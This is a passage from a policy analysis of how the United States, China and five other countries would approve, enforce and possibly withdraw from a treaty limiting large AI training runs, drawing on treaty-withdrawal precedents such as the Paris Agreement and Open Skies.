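| By hour 24 | Inspectors enter with an FBI agent | The warrant may not cover the code and logs they need |
| After entry | Inspectors count chips and check jobs | Files may be encrypted or missing, and staff may refuse to talk |

Getting the warrant is the most likely cause of delay. The draft agreement requires only "credible information" for a challenge inspection, which may be a lower standard than probable cause. China's best evidence might come from a spy it did not want to expose. Satellite images and electricity bills could show that the warehouse was full of chips in use, but the chips might be running an existing model, which the draft allows.

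Congress could make the judge's decision easier by requiring owners to declare every cluster above the size limit and making it an offence not to. The government would then need evidence only that the chips were there and that nobody had declared them. A judge could assess this evidence much faster than a dispute about what the chips were computing. The statute could also provide for judges on call day and night.

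To reduce the harm from any remaining delay, the statute could let officials order the operator to stop the chips and preserve its logs for 24 or 48 hours while a judge considered the warrant. A court would probably want some evidence before such an order took effect, and a quick hearing afterwards. If the company had done nothing wrong, the government could compensate it. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a day's pause for 2,000 chips would cost $96,000.

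If the judge refused the warrant, the United States would miss the 24-hour deadline and breach the agreement. Negotiators could prevent the breach by including an allowance for constitutional limits on searches, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. China would probably ask for something in return, because its government is much less likely to lose such a case in court. The United States could offer other evidence, such as power records or readings taken from outside the building, whenever a judge kept inspectors out.

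## Making a US commitment outlast the president who made it

An AI agreement could win approval in Congress, survive every court challenge and still end soon after a new president took office. The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it leaves them. Since 1899, presidents have increasingly ended treaties without seeking approval from the Senate or Congress. A government deciding whether to limit its own AI training in return for an American promise would have to allow for the risk that a later president would withdraw.

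### Goldwater v. Carter

The Supreme Court has had one good chance to decide who may end a treaty. In 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would recognise the People's Republic of China and end its mutual defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Goldwater v. Carter* recounts that a district court blocked the termination because historical practice required the Senate to take part. A federal appeals court then ruled for Carter.

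The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* in December 1979 without briefing or oral argument, and no reasoning won a majority. Four justices considered the dispute a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Powell rejected that view but thought the lawsuit premature. He noted that Congress had taken no official action against Carter, since the Senate had never held a final vote on a resolution claiming a role in ending treaties. Justice Marshall agreed with the result and gave no reasons. Only Justice Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the merits. He reasoned that ending the treaty was part of recognising the government in Beijing, an argument that would not help a president who wanted to leave an AI agreement.

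The Court also set aside the appeals court's ruling, so Carter's victory created no precedent on the main question. In 2002 a district judge dismissed a similar lawsuit over President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Presidents have been able to leave treaties because nobody has stopped them. Some scholars object that this practice does not give presidents a legal right to withdraw, according to E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*.

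### Whether Congress can restrict withdrawal

The executive branch's fullest recent defence of its position concerns the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the government to notify it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. On 22 May 2020 the Trump administration told Congress that it was leaving the treaty and would not wait 120 days to give notice.

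*Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues that using a treaty's exit clause is the president's job because it is part of carrying out the treaty and requires notifying foreign governments, which only the president may do on the country's behalf. The opinion relies on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that would have made the president contradict US policy on Jerusalem in passports. The office also found no case in which Congress had kept a treaty in force against a president's wishes.

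The last point is weaker than it sounds, because the office also found that Congress had hardly ever tried. In 1798, however, Congress declared that the country's treaties with France were no longer binding, and Thomas Jefferson wrote three years later that only an act of the legislature could do this. *Zivotofsky* concerned the recognition of foreign governments, a narrower subject than treaties in general. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court also said in that case that the president "is not free from the ordinary controls and checks of Congress" in foreign affairs.

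In the mainstream view, a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty if international law allows it and neither a statute nor the Senate's resolution of consent has limited withdrawal. Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith describe this view in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues for a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving a treaty would need the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate, much as joining does. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, call the rule compelling but untested.

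Congress has passed one clear restriction on treaty withdrawal, the U.S. Code's *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, enacted in 2023. Under this law, a president may not leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also bars using federal funds to support a withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty*.

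A president who defied this statute would be in a weaker position than Carter was. Under Justice Jackson's 1952 framework, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress, and *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) applies that description to a withdrawal from NATO. Powell's objection that Congress had not acted would also no longer apply. According to a Lawfare analysis, the statute's drafters wanted to put Congress in the strongest possible position to sue. Still, a court could side with the Office of Legal Counsel, or find that the particular members of Congress who sued had no right to do so.

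In April 2026, President Trump told reporters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO (Council on Foreign Relations, *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?*, 2026). In September, a House Democrat and a House Republican introduced a bill that would end any withdrawal from NATO after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, 2026).

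### What a new president could undo

In current practice, the form of an agreement has little effect on how easily a president can leave it, but more effect on what remains after withdrawal.

| Form | How a president could end it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding instrument | Stop observing it | Usually nothing |
| Sole executive agreement | Give notice under its terms | Usually nothing, unless Congress has passed a related statute |
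| Congressional-executive agreement | Give notice, though some scholars say Congress must approve | The approving statute's domestic rules, unless they expire with the agreement |
| Article II treaty | Give notice, unless a valid condition prevents it | Any implementing legislation, and arguably the Senate's consent |

In 2018, the Office of Legal Counsel applied its reasoning to congressional-executive agreements and concluded that the president could lawfully withdraw from NAFTA (Klehm 2020, *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations*).

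Implementing legislation offers the strongest protection available in US law because it stays in force until Congress repeals it, but Congress can lose that protection through careless drafting. Statutes for free trade agreements often provide that their rules lapse when the agreement ends, and an AI statute that copied this wording would lapse on the day the United States withdrew. A ban on exceeding "the agreement's limit" would also be unclear after withdrawal, so the statute should state the limit as a number.

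Congress should also base the implementing law on its commerce power where it can. If Congress relied only on its power to carry out treaties, a developer could argue that the law lost its constitutional basis when the treaty ended.

### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change is the best evidence of how a change of president affects a commitment. The United States has joined it twice and left it twice, each time without a vote in Congress.

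| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2016 | President Obama's administration accepts the agreement |
| 4 November 2016 | The agreement enters into force |
| June 2017 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| 4 November 2019 | The United States gives formal notice |
| 4 November 2020 | The first withdrawal takes effect, the day after the presidential election |
| 20 January 2021 | President Biden accepts the agreement on his first day in office |
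| 19 February 2021 | The agreement enters into force again for the United States |
| 27 January 2025 | Trump's second administration gives notice |
| 27 January 2026 | The second withdrawal takes effect |

Under the Paris Agreement, a country must wait three years after the agreement enters into force for it before giving notice of withdrawal, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. Nuclear Engineering International's *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement* describes how this rule delayed Trump's first withdrawal for more than three years after the announcement. Biden reversed the withdrawal with a single sentence, published in the White House's *Paris Climate Agreement* (2021), and the United States rejoined after 107 days outside the agreement.

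The second withdrawal took only a year. The three-year wait had expired in February 2024, so the administration could give notice within a week of taking office, as the official record in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) shows. The same clause had delayed Trump's first withdrawal for most of his term because Obama joined the agreement only a few months before leaving office. Biden joined at the start of his term, so the waiting period ended before Trump returned.

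### The January 2026 withdrawals

Senate consent did not stop Trump from ordering the government to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change on 7 January 2026, along with 65 other international bodies. The Senate had approved the convention in 1992 without opposition. It never voted on the Paris Agreement, which rests on the convention.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 35 non-UN and 31 UN bodies that it describes as contrary to US interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

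The order defined withdrawal from the UN bodies as ending participation and funding as far as the law permitted. Ending these does not end a treaty obligation, so the administration still had to notify the UN. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the US withdrawal from the climate convention takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

Biniaz and Galbraith point out that in 2025, while still a party, the United States did not attend key meetings or submit a mandatory report on its greenhouse gas emissions. A president could similarly stop sending incident reports under an AI agreement, or turn inspectors away, long before a withdrawal took effect. This would breach the agreement, but a notice clause alone could not prevent it.

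### Rejoining on the old consent

Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid, so a future president could rejoin the climate convention without another vote. The Senate's resolution does not limit that consent to a single, unbroken period of membership. Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate* also quotes Galbraith's earlier argument from symmetry that if one president can withdraw alone, the next should be able to rejoin alone.

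A reasonable objection is that the senators of 1992 were voting on whether to join a new treaty, not on whether to return decades later to one that had changed. But the text of the resolution supports Galbraith's view, and the courts' reluctance to review withdrawals would probably protect a president who rejoined. *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026) notes that no Supreme Court precedent settles either question.

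If Galbraith is right, a president who took office on 20 January 2029 could bring the United States back into the convention by 20 April, since rejoining takes 90 days. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, which takes another 30 days. Congress could prevent this by passing a law revoking the old consent.

The Senate could state in its resolution of consent to an AI treaty whether that consent would also cover rejoining after a withdrawal. Rejoining would accomplish less than it does for a climate agreement, because a developer might train a model far above the treaty's limit while the United States was outside, and the model would still exist when the country came back. The other parties might also have left. After the United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, President Biden decided not to rejoin, and Russia left in December 2021.

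### Ways to make leaving harder

Negotiators can start with a long notice period for withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention, a government can revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect, so a new president could cancel a predecessor's withdrawal if the notice period were still running on inauguration day.

The US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty took effect on 22 November 2020, 59 days before Biden took office and could have cancelled it. The treaty required six months' notice. If the administration had observed the 120-day wait that Congress ordered, it could not have given notice until 19 September, and the United States would have remained a party until March 2021. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020), a former Canadian negotiator proposed that the other members pause the treaty one minute before the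 deadline so that Biden could cancel the withdrawal, but they did not adopt the proposal.

Congress could also impose a condition like the one for NATO. The legal case for it would be strongest if it were part of the statute or resolution approving the AI agreement, because a president who ratified the agreement on those terms would have accepted them. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably still object. In 1979 it advised that the Senate could not require its own approval for withdrawal from the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), even through a reservation. A long notice period for withdrawal would help by giving courts time to rule on the condition. In *Goldwater*, the Supreme Court acted less than three weeks before the Taiwan treaty ended, even though Carter had given a year's notice.

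A standalone domestic statute avoids this constitutional argument, because everyone accepts that a president cannot repeal a law. The details need to be in the statute itself. US climate policy relied heavily on agency decisions under the Clean Air Act, and Trump's administration repealed the finding on which many of them rested. A later administration could similarly undo a training limit set only by an agency. Even a statutory limit depends on federal officials to enforce it, and courts rarely order them to prosecute. Letting state attorneys general sue developers would reduce that dependence.

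The last approach is to ensure that a country loses something by leaving. It could lose the right to inspect its rivals' data centres and to see their incident reports. The remaining parties could also restrict sales of advanced chips to it. This threat would be less credible against the United States than against most countries because the United States designs many of the best chips, but American companies still depend on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines. Such losses deter withdrawal only if the president cares about them, and the United States gave up its vote in the climate negotiations without much apparent hesitation.

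### An AI agreement with twelve months' notice

Suppose the sample agreement enters into force for the United States on 1 July 2028, together with a statute that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Either side can leave on twelve months' notice. That November, voters elect a president who promised to withdraw.

| Date | What happens | US obligation to other parties | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2028 | The agreement enters into force | Begins | The ban applies |
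| 20 January 2029 | The new president gives notice | Continues | The ban applies |
| During 2029 | The administration cuts back inspections | Continues, so the United States may be in breach | The ban applies, but officials may not enforce it |
| 20 January 2030 | The withdrawal takes effect | Ends | The ban applies unless Congress has repealed it |
| January 2031 | A new Congress meets after the midterm elections | None | Congress can keep or repeal the ban |
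| 20 January 2033 | Another president may take office | Could resume if the president rejoins | Depends on what Congress has done |

The agreement would bind the United States for less than 19 months. From January 2030, American developers would still face the ban, but China would have no obligation to the United States in return. That would give the developers a strong argument for repeal. Congress could prepare for this by writing the ban to lapse if China exceeded the limit, but not merely because the president had withdrawn.

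If Congress repealed the ban, a company with 2,000 H100 chips could pass the old threshold within a week. Both countries could also spend the notice year buying chips and preparing training runs, so a longer notice period would not necessarily make ending the agreement safer.

With a waiting period like the one in the Paris Agreement, the new president could not give notice until 1 July 2031, and the withdrawal would take effect on 1 July 2032, four months before the next presidential election.

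The twelve-month notice clause alone would be more useful against a departing president. If the president gave notice after 20 January 2028 under an agreement already in force, the notice period would still be running when a successor took office on 20 January 2029, and the successor could cancel the notice.

### The case for an easy exit

An agreement that is hard to leave may also be hard to join. The legal scholar Curtis Bradley, whom the Office of Legal Counsel cites, observes that the Senate routinely consents to treaties with withdrawal clauses, knowing that presidents claim the power to withdraw on their own. According to the Office of Legal Counsel (2018), Congress even required trade agreements such as NAFTA to include a right of termination to qualify for the faster voting procedure. These practices suggest that legislators value an exit, but they do not show how many would vote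 against an agreement without one.

The argument has some force for AI because so much about the technology is uncertain. A senator who doubts that a limit of 10^24 FLOP is right might accept it for a few years, but few people could honestly be confident enough in such a limit to make it permanent.

The democratic argument against limiting a president's power to withdraw is also serious. Voters who elect a president on a promise to leave an agreement can reasonably expect the president to leave it, and an agreement that outlasts several elections lets past majorities govern present ones. But voters also elect Congress. Under the NATO statute, a president who wants to leave needs either two-thirds of the Senate or an ordinary act of Congress, so a determined majority can still reverse the commitment. Koh's rule offers a similar choice. Requiring two-thirds of the Senate in every case would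 be much harder to defend, because 34 senators could keep the country in an agreement that most of Congress wanted to leave.

An easy exit also weakens an agreement before anyone uses it. If China expected the United States to leave in 2030, it would have good reason to keep chips and researchers ready, and American officials would then suspect China of planning to cheat. Even if withdrawal were restricted, the United States could still suspend the agreement if its partner cheated, because international law allows suspension after a serious breach.

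Negotiators could instead set dates for deciding whether to continue an agreement. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada includes a joint review at which the three countries can extend its term or allow it to expire. Reviewing an AI agreement once in each presidential term would give voters a regular opportunity to change course, but other governments would know when the American commitment was most likely to end.

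## Parliamentary approval and domestic effect in other countries

Every other party to the sample agreement would have to approve it through its own domestic procedure. Few countries require anything like the US Senate's two-thirds vote, and some let the government ratify without a parliamentary vote. Countries differ more in how the agreement then takes effect in domestic law.

### Dualist and monist systems

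In a dualist system, such as the United Kingdom's, a treaty changes domestic law only through a statute. In a monist system, such as the Netherlands', a treaty can take effect directly. The United Kingdom requires a statute partly because ministers can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament, so if treaties changed the law automatically, ministers could legislate alone. Monist constitutions usually prevent this by requiring parliament to approve the treaty first.

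The labels "monist" and "dualist" do not reliably predict how a country would treat an AI agreement, because most countries mix the two approaches. The US Constitution calls treaties the law of the land, which sounds monist, but José Medellín could not enforce one in Texas. Britain is dualist, but its courts read ambiguous statutes on the presumption that Parliament did not intend to break the country's treaties.

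Even in a monist country, a court can apply a treaty provision only if it is precise enough to decide a case. A numerical training limit could be precise enough, but a promise to "take appropriate measures against dangerous training" leaves the choice of measures to the government. Treaties also rank differently across countries, overriding conflicting statutes in the Netherlands and Japan but not always in the United States. Monist countries, like dualist ones, generally need a statute before they can punish anyone for violating a treaty.

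### The United Kingdom

British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without a statute. From 1924 a convention called the Ponsonby rule required them to show Parliament a treaty at least 21 days before ratifying it. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, describes this as a negative procedure, in which the government can ratify a treaty unless Parliament objects.

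The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 turned the convention into law. Ministers must lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days, which usually takes more than a month. Either House can object by an ordinary majority. If the Lords object, ministers can still ratify after explaining why. If the Commons object, explaining why starts another 21-day period, in which the Commons can object again. By objecting repeatedly, the Commons could delay ratification indefinitely, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. But ministers don't have to provide time for a debate, and in exceptional circumstances they can skip the procedure.

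The Commons never used this power in the act's first fifteen years. In a Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, one speaker described the Lords' role as, at best, "the power to ask the Government to think again about ratification". The act also excludes most decisions made under a treaty unless they amend it, so new training thresholds under duty 5 might never come before Parliament.

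Parliament has more control over the implementing statute. In *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled 8–3 that ministers could not begin leaving the European Union without an Act of Parliament, because leaving would remove rights people held in domestic law. The majority relied on a much older rule that ministers can make and leave treaties but cannot use that power to change domestic law. Ratifying the sample agreement would therefore not give any British official the power to stop a training run. The Foreign Office usually waits for the necessary legislation before it ratifies.

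Once Parliament had legislated, few legal obstacles would remain. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998 a judge could declare a ban on publishing research incompatible with freedom of expression, but the ban would stay in force until ministers or Parliament changed it. Inspections would be simpler than in the United States. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 lets a minister authorise international inspectors to enter a site and makes it an offence to obstruct them, and an AI statute could include the same provisions.

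### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wants the G20 countries to agree it at their November 2027 summit, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four "guardrails" but does not specify the Compact's legal form. G20 leaders normally issue non-binding declarations, and Burnham could accept the Compact in that form at the summit without notifying Parliament. A binding version that required ratification would have to go through the 21-day procedure.

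In either form, AI companies would have to do most of the practical work, and without a statute the government can only ask them to cooperate.

| Guardrail | What the government could do alone | What would need an Act, or regulations under one |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control of AI | Set rules for its own AI systems | A power to stop a company's training run or release |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents | Share its own reports and any that companies volunteer | A duty on developers to report |
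| Independent experts check developers | Test models that companies choose to share | A right of access to models and premises |
| AI serves good purposes and stays away from bad actors | Fund beneficial research | A ban on releasing dangerous model weights |

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the government's AI Security Institute tests new models before release but cannot compel companies to provide them. This caused problems in September, when the White House reportedly asked US companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of mandatory incident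 reporting and of a power to halt deployment.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might fill some of these gaps. In October the government tabled an amendment that would allow it to inspect AI companies and require developers to test their models, according to Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The powers would cover foreign developers if, for example, a British energy company relied on their models. They would be a poor basis for a limit on training, though, because a developer could train a huge model without supplying it to any essential service.

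The bill could even hinder duty 1. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government also wants to restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. If this restriction covers companies' incident reports, the government would need an exception to pass them to China.

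Burnham wants to agree international principles before introducing a dedicated AI bill. On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing, warning that Britain could lose access to foreign models if it imposed rules alone (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). Research cited by Smith gives this concern some support, finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States.

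The objection is much weaker against rules that the United States and China also adopt, because developers could not avoid those by staying out of Britain. But if ministers start drafting a bill only after the summit, Britain may have promised things that it cannot yet require companies to do.

### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia inherited the British approach, in which the government ratifies treaties and parliament passes any necessary statutes. Under a 2008 policy, Canada's government normally presents a treaty to the House of Commons for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Australia's government normally allows 15 or 20 sitting days, during which a parliamentary committee examines the treaty. Neither country requires a parliamentary vote to approve a treaty.

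Canada and the United States differ on whether a treaty can extend the federal legislature's powers. In the 1930s Canada's Parliament passed three laws to implement international conventions on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, struck them down in the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937 because employment was mainly a provincial matter. Lord Atkin wrote that entering into a treaty did not change the division of powers between Parliament and the provinces. Canada's Supreme Court has never overruled the decision. In the United States, by contrast, *Missouri v. Holland* lets a treaty extend the powers of Congress.

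Canada could probably still implement a training limit through federal law. Parliament has sole power over criminal law and can regulate some matters of national concern. In 2021 the Supreme Court relied on the national concern power to uphold a minimum carbon price across Canada, partly because one province's refusal to act could seriously harm the others. Developers could similarly move their largest training runs to a province with no limit. Duty 3 would be harder to implement because education is a provincial matter and Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects researchers' freedom of expression. Duty 4 has a precedent in Parliament's existing law on chemical weapons inspections.

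Australia's federal parliament has much more freedom to implement treaties because the constitution gives it power over "external affairs". In the *Tasmanian Dam* case of 1983, the High Court ruled 4–3 that parliament could use this power to stop Tasmania from building a dam in a World Heritage area. A law that relies on a treaty in this way must be reasonably suited to carrying it out, and the government must provide just terms for any property it acquires. Duty 3 would also be easier for Australia than for most democracies, because the only speech its constitution protects is political communication and the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 already lets the defence minister prohibit the publication of some sensitive technology.

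### The Netherlands

Dutch law gives treaties unusual force. Most treaties need only an ordinary majority in each chamber of parliament, and they are approved without a vote if neither chamber, nor a fifth of the members of either, requests one within 30 days. A treaty that conflicts with the constitution needs two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber.

In the Netherlands, once the government publishes a treaty, any provision suitable for direct application binds people and overrides conflicting statutes. The same rule covers decisions by international bodies, so a new threshold under duty 5 could bind a Dutch developer without another vote in parliament.

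The Dutch Supreme Court has enforced a treaty obligation that left the choice of measures to governments. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires countries to adopt measures that protect people from smoke in indoor public places. The Dutch government exempted small cafés without staff, and a non-smokers' association sued. In 2014 the court found the exemption unlawful because it considered the result required by the convention clear enough to apply. In *Medellín*, the US Supreme Court had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the phrase "undertakes to comply". If the Dutch government exempted a favoured developer from the training limit, a court might well set the exemption aside.

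The Netherlands would still need a statute for criminal penalties and probably for the inspectors' powers. Duty 3 could be the hardest to approve because the constitution forbids requiring permission before publication. A licensing rule for research papers would therefore probably need the two-thirds majority. Dutch courts could not then reject the treaty as unconstitutional, but they would still have to consider the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. As a member of the European Union, the Netherlands may also not be free to make some of these promises alone.

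### Japan

Japan's Cabinet concludes treaties with the approval of the Diet, the national parliament. An ordinary majority in each house is enough, and the lower house can prevail if the upper house disagrees or fails to act within 30 days. Japan approved its 1960 security treaty with the United States without an upper-house vote, amid mass protests.

In 1974 Japan's Foreign Minister, Masayoshi Ohira, told the Diet that the government would seek its approval for agreements that affect legislation, create new spending commitments, or are politically important enough to require ratification. The Cabinet can conclude other agreements alone. It could perhaps accept an exchange of existing incident reports this way, but not duties 2 to 4.

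An approved treaty has domestic force in Japan and ranks above statutes but below the constitution. Japan nevertheless tends to change its statutes before it joins a treaty, which can delay joining for years. The Diet approved the UN convention against organised crime in 2003, but several bills to carry it out failed. Japan did not join until 2017, after it had passed a disputed law against planning serious crimes.

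Japan would need a new statute on AI training, since its 2025 AI law promotes research and contains no penalties. The constitution prohibits censorship, which makes duty 3 the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Inspections should be easier to defend. In 1972 the Supreme Court upheld tax inspections without a warrant because their purpose was not to gather evidence of a crime.

### Switzerland

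In Switzerland, voters can reject a treaty after parliament has approved it. The government needs an ordinary majority in both chambers. Opponents then have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures and force a national vote, which a simple majority of voters decides. This procedure covers treaties that require new federal statutes, so it would apply to the sample agreement.

In Switzerland, a few treaties go to a popular vote automatically and need a majority of both voters and cantons (states). They include treaties to join a "supranational community". Opponents might argue that duty 5 creates one, because an international body would set the thresholds. That argument would probably fail, since the term usually refers to organisations with broad powers over individuals.

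Swiss referendums on treaties can be very close. In 1992, 50.3% of voters rejected membership of the European Economic Area, and in 2021 just under 52% approved a trade agreement with Indonesia. Parliament can attach the implementing statutes to a treaty so that voters decide on both together. That would suit an AI agreement, because a yes vote would approve the licensing system and the inspectors' powers at the same time.

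Treaties become part of Swiss law when they enter into force. Courts usually apply them over conflicting statutes, but may follow the statute if parliament knowingly departed from the treaty. The constitution protects scientific freedom and prohibits censorship, but the courts must apply federal statutes and treaties even if they conflict with it. Researchers opposed to duty 3 might therefore do better in a referendum than in court.

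### China

A major limit on AI training would be of little use without China, which has many of the leading developers outside the United States. China's formal procedure for approving treaties is short. The cabinet, called the State Council, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the president then carries out its decision. The committee has about 170 members and legislates between the full congress's annual sessions.

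China's 1990 law on treaty procedure requires the Standing Committee to consider political treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese statutes, and treaties whose parties agreed to require ratification. The State Council can approve less important agreements itself. The sample agreement needs ratification, so it would go to the Standing Committee.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves treaties by a majority of all its members, including any who are absent. The Communist Party makes the important decision beforehand, and the committee very rarely rejects a proposal from the leadership. In 1999 a highway bill fell one vote short because many members were absent or abstained, but it passed six months later.

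China can ratify an agreement quickly when its leaders want it, because the legislative vote is easy to win, but a treaty can stay unratified for decades if they don't ask for a vote. China signed the Paris Agreement in April 2016 and ratified it that September. It signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998, and has ratified neither.

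The domestic rank of treaties in China is unsettled because the constitution does not address it. A 1986 civil statute gave treaties priority over conflicting civil laws in cases with a foreign element, but the Civil Code that replaced it in 2021 omitted the rule. Similar rules survive in a few statutes, such as the maritime code. The Supreme People's Court has told judges to keep applying treaties in foreign-related commercial cases.

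Those rules are meant for disputes such as a claim over damaged cargo, not for the regulation of an industry. World Trade Organization law is a closer comparison to an AI agreement. In 2002 the court instructed judges to decide trade cases against the government under Chinese law and, where that law allowed more than one reading, to choose one consistent with the treaty. Judges would probably treat an AI agreement the same way, so Chinese regulators would need domestic rules to enforce a training limit.

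Other governments might also worry about China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023. It requires China to perform its treaties in good faith, but also requires that their application not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests. An official could cite this to keep inspectors out of a data centre. The law would not excuse a treaty breach under international law, but a foreign government could hardly challenge the decision in a Chinese court.

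China already controls public AI services quite closely. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires developers to register generative AI services and undergo security assessments, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. However, the 2023 rules on generative AI exempt developers that do not offer services to the public, so a company could train a very large model internally without clearance under those rules. The State Council could close this gap for duty 2 with a licensing regulation, though new crimes would require a statute.

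Duty 3 would face few constitutional obstacles in China. The constitution promises freedom of speech, but no court can strike down a statute for violating it. The difficulty would be economic. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release their model weights, and a ban on doing so would take away one of their main ways of winning users abroad.

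For duty 4, China would have to reconcile inspections with its laws on state secrets and data security. It has already admitted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, supported by regulations that the State Council issued in 1995, before ratification. AI inspectors might ask for training code, however, which chemical inspectors do not.

Coordination between Chinese agencies could be a greater obstacle than any vote. The Asia Society finds that no single Chinese body has both the expertise to test frontier models and authority over them. The foreign ministry negotiates abroad but cannot direct the cyberspace regulator, the planning commission, the police or the armed forces. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, so a State Council regulation alone would not reliably make them obey a training limit. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and could order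 compliance, so his personal support is unusually important.

The agreement should also name Hong Kong. Beijing decides whether each treaty applies there, after consulting the local government. Unless the text covers Hong Kong's data centres, the two sides could later disagree about whether the limit applies to those centres.

### Few vetoes and credible promises

China's procedure makes it easy to enter an agreement if its leaders want one, but the same leaders could quietly abandon it. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), the political scientist Lisa Martin argued that involving legislatures makes international promises more credible. A government that wins a difficult vote shows other countries that the promise has support at home. Approval by China's Standing Committee reveals much less about domestic support. A secret training run is also less likely to come to light in China, which has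 no opposition party, independent courts or free press.

A difficult approval process does not necessarily make an agreement hard to leave. US presidents have withdrawn on their own from treaties that needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and China remained in the Paris Agreement while the United States left twice. China's system also makes failures of implementation less likely, since no court will strike down the implementing statute and no province can refuse to apply it on constitutional grounds. A Chinese negotiator could fairly argue that US commitments are less reliable than China's.

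This is a good answer on withdrawal but a weaker one on secret violations. The number of votes needed to join matters less than whether outsiders can find out what a country does afterwards. Britain also has few formal vetoes, but a breach there would be hard to hide for long because MPs could question ministers, journalists could investigate and companies could sue.

Other governments would therefore have to rely more on inspections in China than in Britain. They could also ask China to publish its training regulation and name the responsible agency before anyone ratified the agreement, and to admit inspectors before the limits took effect. The United States should expect similar demands, given its record of withdrawing from agreements.

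### The seven systems compared

For the sample agreement, the seven systems compare as follows.

| Country | Who approves, and by what majority | How the obligation enters domestic law | Duty 2: training limits | Duty 3: research and weights | Duty 4: inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministers, unless a Commons majority keeps objecting | By statute | Needs an Act | Needs an Act, which courts could criticise but not strike down | Needs an Act, with a model in chemical weapons law |
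| Canada | Cabinet, with no vote required | By federal or provincial statute | Probably within federal power | Provincial powers and the Charter both cause difficulty | Needs a statute that respects Charter limits on searches |
| Australia | Government, with no vote required | By statute, under a broad federal power | Needs a federal statute | Fewer free-speech limits than most democracies | Needs a statute, and payment for any property acquired |
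| Netherlands | Both chambers by ordinary majority, or two-thirds if the treaty conflicts with the constitution | Directly if precise enough, overriding statutes | A clear limit may apply directly, but penalties need a statute | May need the two-thirds majority | Probably needs a statute |
| Japan | The Diet by ordinary majority, with the lower house able to prevail | Directly in principle, but usually with a statute first | Needs a new statute | Vulnerable under the ban on censorship | Needs a statute, but probably not a warrant for routine visits |
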